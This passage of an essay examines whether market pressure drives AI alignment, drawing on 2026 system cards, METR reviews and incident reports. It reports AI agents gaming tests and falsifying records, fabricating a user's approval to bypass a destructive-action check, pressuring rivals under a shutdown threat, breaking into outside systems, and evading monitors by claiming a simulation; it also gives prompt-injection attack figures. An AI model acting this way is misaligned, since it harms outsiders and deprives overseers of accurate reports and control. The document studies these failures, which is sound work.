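Anthropic has measured that tendency in several generations of its Claude models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test that starts with the model partway through a difficult task. The model is short of time and cannot ask anyone for help, and the tempting way to finish would damage something it has no permission to touch. It fails if it does the damage or if it gives up without looking for a safe alternative, so it cannot score well by refusing everything.

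*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card, gives failure rates of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. These rates combine trials that ended in a destructive action (0.3 per cent for Mythos Preview) with trials in which the model gave up too easily (0.5 per cent).

This is a very large improvement, though the setting was artificial, because another AI model made up the results of every command. Anthropic reports that in about 9 per cent of trials Opus 4.7, a later model than Opus 4.6, remarked that it was being tested, mostly because the simulated results were inconsistent. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did so in only about 1 per cent of trials, so open suspicion cannot explain much of the difference between those two, though either might have noticed a test without mentioning it.

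In a second test, Anthropic took records of real internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each record just before that point and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next step. Mythos Preview chose a destructive step 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6. These rates are high because Anthropic picked sessions that had gone wrong and counted borderline cases. But they suggest that in the hardest situations the new model acts destructively about half as often as its predecessor, rather than a tenth as often.

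Most businesses could not buy Mythos Preview, because Anthropic restricted access to it over its hacking abilities. The models that followed did not improve steadily. Anthropic says that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June, rates their behaviour slightly worse overall than Mythos Preview's, and says that they still sometimes act destructively to achieve a user's goal.

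The next version, Fable 5.1, got past Anthropic's check requiring a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation by making up a quotation in which the user approved. The model seems to have been trying to finish its task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports such evasions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the internal outputs the company monitored. But this case would worry an auditor more than a deletion alone, because a company that looked into the deletion afterwards would find an approval on file.

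A lower failure rate also encourages people to use an agent more. If a company gave Mythos Preview 31 times as many risky tasks as it had given Opus 4.5, it could expect about as many failures as before (25.0 / 0.8 ≈ 31). That might still be worthwhile for the company, which would get far more work done with the same number of failures, but less so for anyone outside the company whom the failures hurt.

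Some misconduct doesn't hurt the buyer. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had an early version of Mythos Preview run a vending-machine company against other Claude models. Its instructions were to maximise profit, and it would be shut down if it did not come first. The model got a competitor to depend on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier had forgotten to bill. Neither of the older models in the comparison did these things. An owner who looked only at the accounts would think the agent was an excellent manager. The competitor and the supplier would have reason to complain, but they did not buy the agent.

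### Weakness to prompt injection

An agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection does its owner no harm until somebody exploits it. A company could use one for a year without trouble because no attacker had tried, so its own experience is a poor guide to which product is safer. Buyers need published tests to compare them. The danger also grows as more people use an agent, since one planted message can affect every copy that reads it.

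By these tests, developers have made a lot of progress. *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, says that attackers' success rate fell from about 20 per cent in earlier models to near zero. With help from the British and American governments' AI institutes, the security company Gray Swan has built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that worked against several models in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts has a 6.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5, 4.8 per cent against Opus 5 and 1.0 per cent against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 came out only about three months after Fable 5.

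Other companies' models did much worse. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. Anthropic published this comparison. Its own models had some general filters switched on, and it did not know exactly what protected the others. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the filters don't obviously explain it. If buyers required robustness, few would choose the models at 53 per cent for work that involves reading outsiders' messages. Developers still sell those models, and a buyer who has never suffered an attack may not know about these figures.

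A fixed list of attacks also goes out of date, because real attackers adapt. Gray Swan therefore trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 9 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 57 per cent. Anthropic's additional filters, which inspect what an agent reads before it acts, reduced this to 13 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and could keep trying after a hundred failures. That is fair, but the rise from 9 to 57 per cent came entirely from the change of attacker, so a low score depends partly on how much effort went into the attack.

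Much of the remaining weakness came from another safety measure. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Without the additional filters, all of the stronger attacker's successful attacks went through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. Anthropic had made the new model more robust, but its customers buy a system that still sends some requests to a weaker one. Shah described similar side effects of safety changes at Google.

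The record is better for agents that use a web browser. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. With its strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, by the rule of three. The testers also developed the attacks against an older model, so the results do not show how well attacks designed for Fable 5.1 would work. Anthropic still calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities for agents. It has responded to the problem largely by adding safeguards around the model, as Replit did.

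### Code that passes the tests

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a program that adds 20 per cent tax to an invoice. The company runs two tests, which check that £100 becomes £120 and £250 becomes £300. The agent could write a program that multiplies by 1.2, or it could cheat by writing one that just returns £120 for £100 and £300 for £250. Both programs would pass, and the company might not discover the cheating until it needs to add tax to a different amount, such as £80.

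This is the simplest form of reward hacking. Anthropic measures it by giving models coding tasks whose tests they can pass only by cheating. The table shows the results, as listed by All Things How, beside the same models' results on the destructive-actions test.

| Model | Failures in the destructive-actions test | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
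| Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.8% | 37.5% | 20.0% |

From the first model to the last, failures in the destructive-actions test fell by 97 per cent, while cheating fell by a sixth, from 45.0 to 37.5 per cent. The decline in cheating may be due to chance. All the cheating rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests about 40 trials for each model, so the decline would amount to three trials. The cheating test also exaggerates the problem, because its tasks are impossible and most real tasks have an honest solution.

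Opus 4.7 cheated 45 per cent of the time, as often as the two Opus models before it, but only 12.5 per cent of the time when it was told not to. A line of instructions can therefore reduce the cheating considerably, but a buyer who doesn't know about the fault won't think to add one.

Cheating is hard to remove partly because training can reward it by accident, and the habit can then appear in other tasks. While training Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer, Anthropic found that some practice tasks began at a login screen but supplied no password. A model could guess one, finish the task and earn the reward. Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks with a login screen and no password, in settings where training had not had this flaw. Every Claude model on sale tried to get login details in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacking in about 20 per cent of trials.

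Anthropic examined all its practice tasks for computer use and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an obvious opening for it. It withdrew those tasks from future training until it could improve them, and added new ones that discourage hacking. It had checked the original tasks before using them, but with earlier models that were not capable enough to find some of the openings. This could easily happen again, because each new model is better at finding loopholes than the models that checked its training. Anthropic has said that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

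### How cheating spreads in a team

Businesses increasingly use agents in teams, where each can read and build on the others' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether one agent's cheating affects the rest. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

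Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which marked each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models reacted the same way, though not always as strongly. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

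A third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they read that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams, 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence was true and left the rule against cheating in place, and a company might well include a similar one to explain how its software works.

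Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a faulty test that no honest program could pass.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. When the record contained one cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that companies accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted. Both take time, and a company that believes its agents are doing well has little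 reason to adopt them.

Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the next problem. In a smaller experiment, however, agents that moved on to a new problem within the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent if they had not.

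The experiments all used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid supplied the first cheat. A case at Google DeepMind shows that agents can also start cheating by themselves. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make an unproved statement trivially true by changing what the symbols in the theorem meant. The checking program accepted the result and added it to a shared library, where other agents found it while looking for good techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems.

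### Does progress follow visibility?

For Anthropic's models up to Mythos Preview, the answer is broadly yes. As Akash expected, the failure that customers notice first almost disappeared from the tests, while the one that resembles good work hardly changed.

The reason may instead be how easy each fault is to define, rather than how visible it is. Deleting a database without permission is easy to define, so a developer can train against it directly, whereas cheating takes many forms and is harder to define. Anthropic was measuring the cheating, yet the rate stayed at 45 per cent through three Opus models. Either the fault was hard to fix or Anthropic felt less pressure to fix it than it would have if customers had been complaining, and the figures do not show which.

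More recent results do not fit the pattern. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. With so few trials, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as 3.6 per cent, but that is far below 94 per cent. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that the older Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

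Anthropic's training records also show improvement. In one large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 per cent for earlier models. On another set of tasks, the rate of reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done fell from 0.59 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Some of this improvement may have come from making the tasks harder to cheat on rather than making the model less inclined to cheat, because Anthropic's classifier still flagged at least 20 per cent of Mythos 5.1's attempts at some tasks for trying to get answers from outside.

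One explanation for these gains, which would support Garfinkel's view, is that AI companies also use the agents they sell. The Mythos 5 card lists cases from Anthropic's own work in which Claude falsely said it had tested something end to end, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic's engineers would have relied on that code.

That explanation works less well for faults that don't interfere with anyone's work. Outside testers gave two early versions of Mythos Preview the record of an AI agent that had begun to sabotage safety research, and let the model continue from there. The later version carried on with the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview carried on, its output misrepresented its reasoning 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. The testers had written the start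 of the sabotage themselves and never saw the model start any on its own, so this may never happen in ordinary use. But the behaviour got worse in the same model generation in which destructive accidents nearly disappeared from Anthropic's tests.

All these comparisons also leave out faults that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic admitted in 2026 that its pre-release checks had not revealed serious misbehaviour that was discovered later. If its own researchers can miss such a fault while looking for problems, its customers are unlikely to demand a fix.

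## Has alignment kept pace with the danger of frontier models?

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-aligned model it had released. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) nevertheless puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The two judgements are compatible, because the danger depends on how much damage a model does when it misbehaves as well as how often it misbehaves. Suppose an older model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and does $1,000 of damage each time, so the expected harm is $1 per task. Its successor misbehaves in only one task out of 10,000, but it can reach more important systems and does $100,000 of damage each time. The expected harm is now $10 per task, ten times what it was, even though misbehaviour is ten times rarer. If people also trust the new model with five times as much work, the total expected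 harm is fifty times what it was.

Anthropic's reasons were that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at getting around restrictions, and that staff let it work more independently. To do harm, a model has to attempt something harmful and succeed. Alignment training makes an attempt less likely, but greater skill makes success more likely unless monitoring and security also improve.

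Destructive actions have fallen steeply in Anthropic's tests, but we also need to know how much damage each remaining failure could do. This is much harder to measure, because the worst harms have not happened. Anthropic worries most about models that work inside a powerful organisation, such as an AI company. A model there could deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in important code, or corrupt the data that will train its successors. Anthropic concentrates on cases that could make a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by half. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have seen frontier models do small things of this kind, such as covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions.

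### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk in small steps. In February 2026 it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Two months later it rated the risk from Mythos Preview slightly higher. In August it raised the rating to "low", in an assessment of its models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5. It added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the choice was a matter of judgement. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It found that this model was better than earlier ones at acting covertly, but not good enough at it to change the conclusion.

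Behaviour did not improve steadily over the same months. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5, an older model.

The case for a low rating depends heavily on experience with earlier models. In April Anthropic argued that models up to Opus 4.6 were not skilled enough to hide harmful aims consistently across so much use. If any of them had such aims, somebody would probably have seen warning signs, and nobody did. Anthropic concluded that its training tends not to produce such aims. This is Shah's argument about early warnings applied to a single company. Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than previous models had been over theirs. It also conceded that a model might decide never to do anything people would notice,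 as in Bostrom's story, though it thought this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August assessment, combines four arguments of this kind to conclude that severe, hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Each argument alone supports a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic trained the models in question support only "somewhat unlikely".

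Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose each of the four arguments is wrong about one dangerous model in four. All four will be wrong about only one in 256 (0.25⁴) if their errors are unrelated, but still one in four if a single cause makes them fail together. A model that was unusually good at hiding its aims could be such a cause, since it might look harmless both in tests and in everyday work. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes. If a model did have hidden aims, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe.

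### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 showed how much damage a familiar fault can do in a more capable model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to pass a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack for METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they trace it to tasks that no agent could have completed honestly.

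On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking benchmark. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that other agents were running at the same time, and one set up a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

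The agents soon organised themselves. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with more computing power, which assigned jobs to the others. Some agents risked their own pass mark to run experiments whose results would help the group. About 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

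The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, the agents were seeking information from Hugging Face about how the benchmark scored them. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had apparently not set up any such check, but the agents still did a lot of research into altering their own records. They made small, successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records that the researchers examined.

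This is reward hacking, as in the tax program that only passes its tests. The buyer of that program loses some money or time, but at OpenAI hundreds of agents pursued the same kind of goal together and broke into another company. The falsified records also show a weakness of monitoring, since an investigator who reads one may not learn what the agent did.

Wijk and colleagues admit that the evidence has gaps. They had more than a thousand very long records to read and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, though the researchers say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the removals they point out. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The researchers also say they knew a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting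 outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

In a later break-in, on 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI promised tighter safeguards for its research model. California has since sued the company over the Hugging Face attack.

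### Claude on the real internet

By September, Anthropic had also found four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

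In one case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from various points. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

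Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of these systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

In July Anthropic said that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it conceded that it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from what the models wrote. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the internet was real. Strengthening the evidence did not change what the model did until the evidence left no room for doubt.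 Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and was reckless about the harm it might do.

The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about the past, but it doesn't measure how often Claude would attack someone if it had the chance, because in most of those records Claude probably had no way to reach the internet.

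The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute did not know when, if ever, the agent understood that its actions were real.

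According to The Record, the institute said its own test design had partly made the incident possible. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had not told the models to stay off the internet. Even so, it had not expected misbehaviour this severe.

Anthropic argues that these were extreme versions of faults it had already described, not a new kind of misalignment. In its own four incidents, Claude kept trying to complete its assigned exercise and did not coordinate with other agents. Unlike some of OpenAI's agents, it also did not hide its actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as to the models. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says the filters it sells with Fable 5 would have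 blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

This defence is persuasive about today's products but less so about monitoring. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, caught two of those three incidents but would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

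### Beyond the reach of customers

All of these incidents happened in testing, during work that no customer had asked for. They harmed outsiders who had no contract with the model's developer, including a security company, a software developer and Hugging Face. Some of the models were not on sale. The usual commercial correction, in which a buyer complains and the seller fixes the product, could not have started.

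The safeguards during these tests were also weaker than those customers get. Developers normally switch off the filters against hacking to find out what the model itself can do. Commercial pressure may have helped produce good filters for the product, but it did not keep the test environments properly closed.

Developers did not find this dangerous behaviour in time, which weakens the optimistic argument that finding it is the purpose of testing. Anthropic says it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release checks. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, after it had released several stronger models.

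Both companies responded once the incidents were known, but the harm had already happened. They were responding to investigators, journalists and the prospect of legal trouble, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### METR's second opinion

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low in July. Their main reason is that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They give less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

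Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked fairly quickly, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and not investigating the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

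METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more to this debate than the agreement itself, because a model that is safe only for lack of skill may become dangerous as it improves. Suppose an accounting agent has never emptied the company's bank account. A more skilful version may be just as safe if the agent has no tendency to steal, but if it simply doesn't know how to get past the payment controls, its good record will last only until it learns. Companies compete to make their models more capable, so safety that depends on a lack of skill tends to disappear in the ordinary course of business. METR was not convinced that alignment or monitoring was ready to replace it.

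It is hard to say how long limited capability will keep protecting people, and AI that speeds up AI research could shorten that time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on much more private information than the October review, again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July. But METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

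Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for a safety case that rests on what models cannot do, because such a case depends on knowing where their limits are. Since July, Anthropic has also released Fable 5.1 and then, in November, Fable 5.2, so a judgement about the summer's models no longer covers the strongest ones on sale.

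### When a model recognises a test

Alignment tests could in principle provide confidence in models that are no longer too weak to be dangerous, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real situations of a certain kind, but detects nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real use but detects 99 tests out of 100, it will misbehave in only 0.1 per cent of tests, and the developer will see a tenfold improvement.

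Something like this may have happened after the British tests. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar situations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to notice tests. Asking the models does not settle the matter, since the system card for Mythos 5.1 describes evidence from inside the model that it sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

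Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before each such action, the newer models correctly wrote that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped if real people had been at risk. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was attacking real systems, so such a statement gives little assurance that nobody will get hurt.

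Anthropic's main behavioural test has other weaknesses, several of which the company lists itself. The test did not include very long tasks, groups of agents, or impossible tasks. The attack on Hugging Face involved all three. Anthropic's own incidents each involved a single agent, but the agents worked for 10 to 34 hours, in at least some cases on exercises with no permitted solution. Developers can add impossible tasks fairly easily, and Anthropic has now done so. It is much harder to build a convincing imitation of the real internet, or of a thousand agents working for a week.

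Another AI model conducts and marks most of this test. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Opus that cheated at its tasks, and it still passed the test with a slightly better overall score than before. The test helps find faults that somebody has thought to look for, but a good score does not show that the model has no others.

### Training a model to please its grader

A model can do well in tests and badly elsewhere without a secret plan. It may have learned to care about what its grader wants, because training rewards that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) tested this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then watched whose wishes it followed.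 Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

A user would not normally notice that an accounting agent cared only about satisfying its grader, because such an agent will keep accurate books if the grader rewards accuracy. The fault appears when the grader makes a mistake or when the agent decides that no grader is present. It would therefore barely show up in sales data, and it could grow while the product improved.

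The training run that Højmark and colleagues studied included no safety training. Their result is good evidence that reinforcement learning on tasks can push a model towards its grader, but much weaker evidence about products whose developers also train them to behave well. It also comes from a single run of a model that is now old.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), published on 3 December, suggests that the pressure may be more general. It sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

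To see why, take a simplified example in which a developer gives a model a million practice attempts. If they are split evenly among ten kinds of task, the model gets 100,000 attempts at each and can learn a lot about that kind. With 10,000 kinds, it gets only 100 attempts at each, so training has little chance to reinforce a trick that works on just one kind. But a habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all million attempts, so training keeps strengthening it.

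Companies have a commercial reason to provide varied training, because it also helps make a general agent useful. But the prediction does not mean that varied training must produce a misaligned model, because trying to do what the user intends also works almost everywhere. Training distinguishes that strategy from pleasing the grader only on tasks where the two conflict, and on those tasks a faulty grader rewards the wrong one. The result therefore depends a lot on how many tasks are faulty, and about half of Anthropic's practice tasks for computer use were.

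The developers do not dispute that this is a problem. Employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic worked on the December paper, and both companies have said that they slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Anthropic also has some evidence that training can reduce the problem. When it added more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning, its models became less likely to twist evidence to continue with a task, as measured by a test kept out of training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in that comparison, did so least. But Anthropic could not find a single cause of the behaviour in Mythos 5, so it cannot be sure that it has removed whatever caused it.

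Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubts that outsiders can check such claims from what companies now publish. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models better behaved or merely taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. She would like companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, in enough detail for a competitor to repeat the work and for other scientists to dispute the conclusions.

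## What companies do when safety costs money or time

Companies fix many faults because doing so improves the product. We learn more about market pressure from what they do when safety delays a sale or takes staff and computing power that could have gone into a stronger model.

The most direct evidence would be the share of its resources that each company devotes to alignment, but no reliable public figure exists for any leading developer. Even a company that wanted to publish one would have trouble calculating it, because the same work can serve both alignment and the product. Training on human ratings made InstructGPT both better aligned and easier to sell, so its cost could count as either kind of spending. Stopping a coding agent from faking its tests also serves both purposes.

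Companies rarely make public promises about spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to Superalignment, a new team that was to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share. This is one case from several years ago, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI spends now.

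### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards a model would need at each level. Anthropic promised to stop if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

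Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now commits to some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and recommends stricter ones to the whole industry without committing to adopt them alone. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. But the old policy required protection, at a later level, against governments that try to steal a model's weights, and the new policy only recommends it. In place of the pause, Anthropic publishes safety goals on which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

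Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous level, but the evidence was often ambiguous. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that they are unlikely to help someone make a weapon. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Finally, one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

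Anthropic, itself one of the competing developers, also argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This is much the same danger as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of pressure it had not yet fully faced.

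The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a new level, since this could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had, however, already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the old policy did not yet require it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

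How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the promise had been. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. But many people had thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have gotten this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. One reader said in the comments that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

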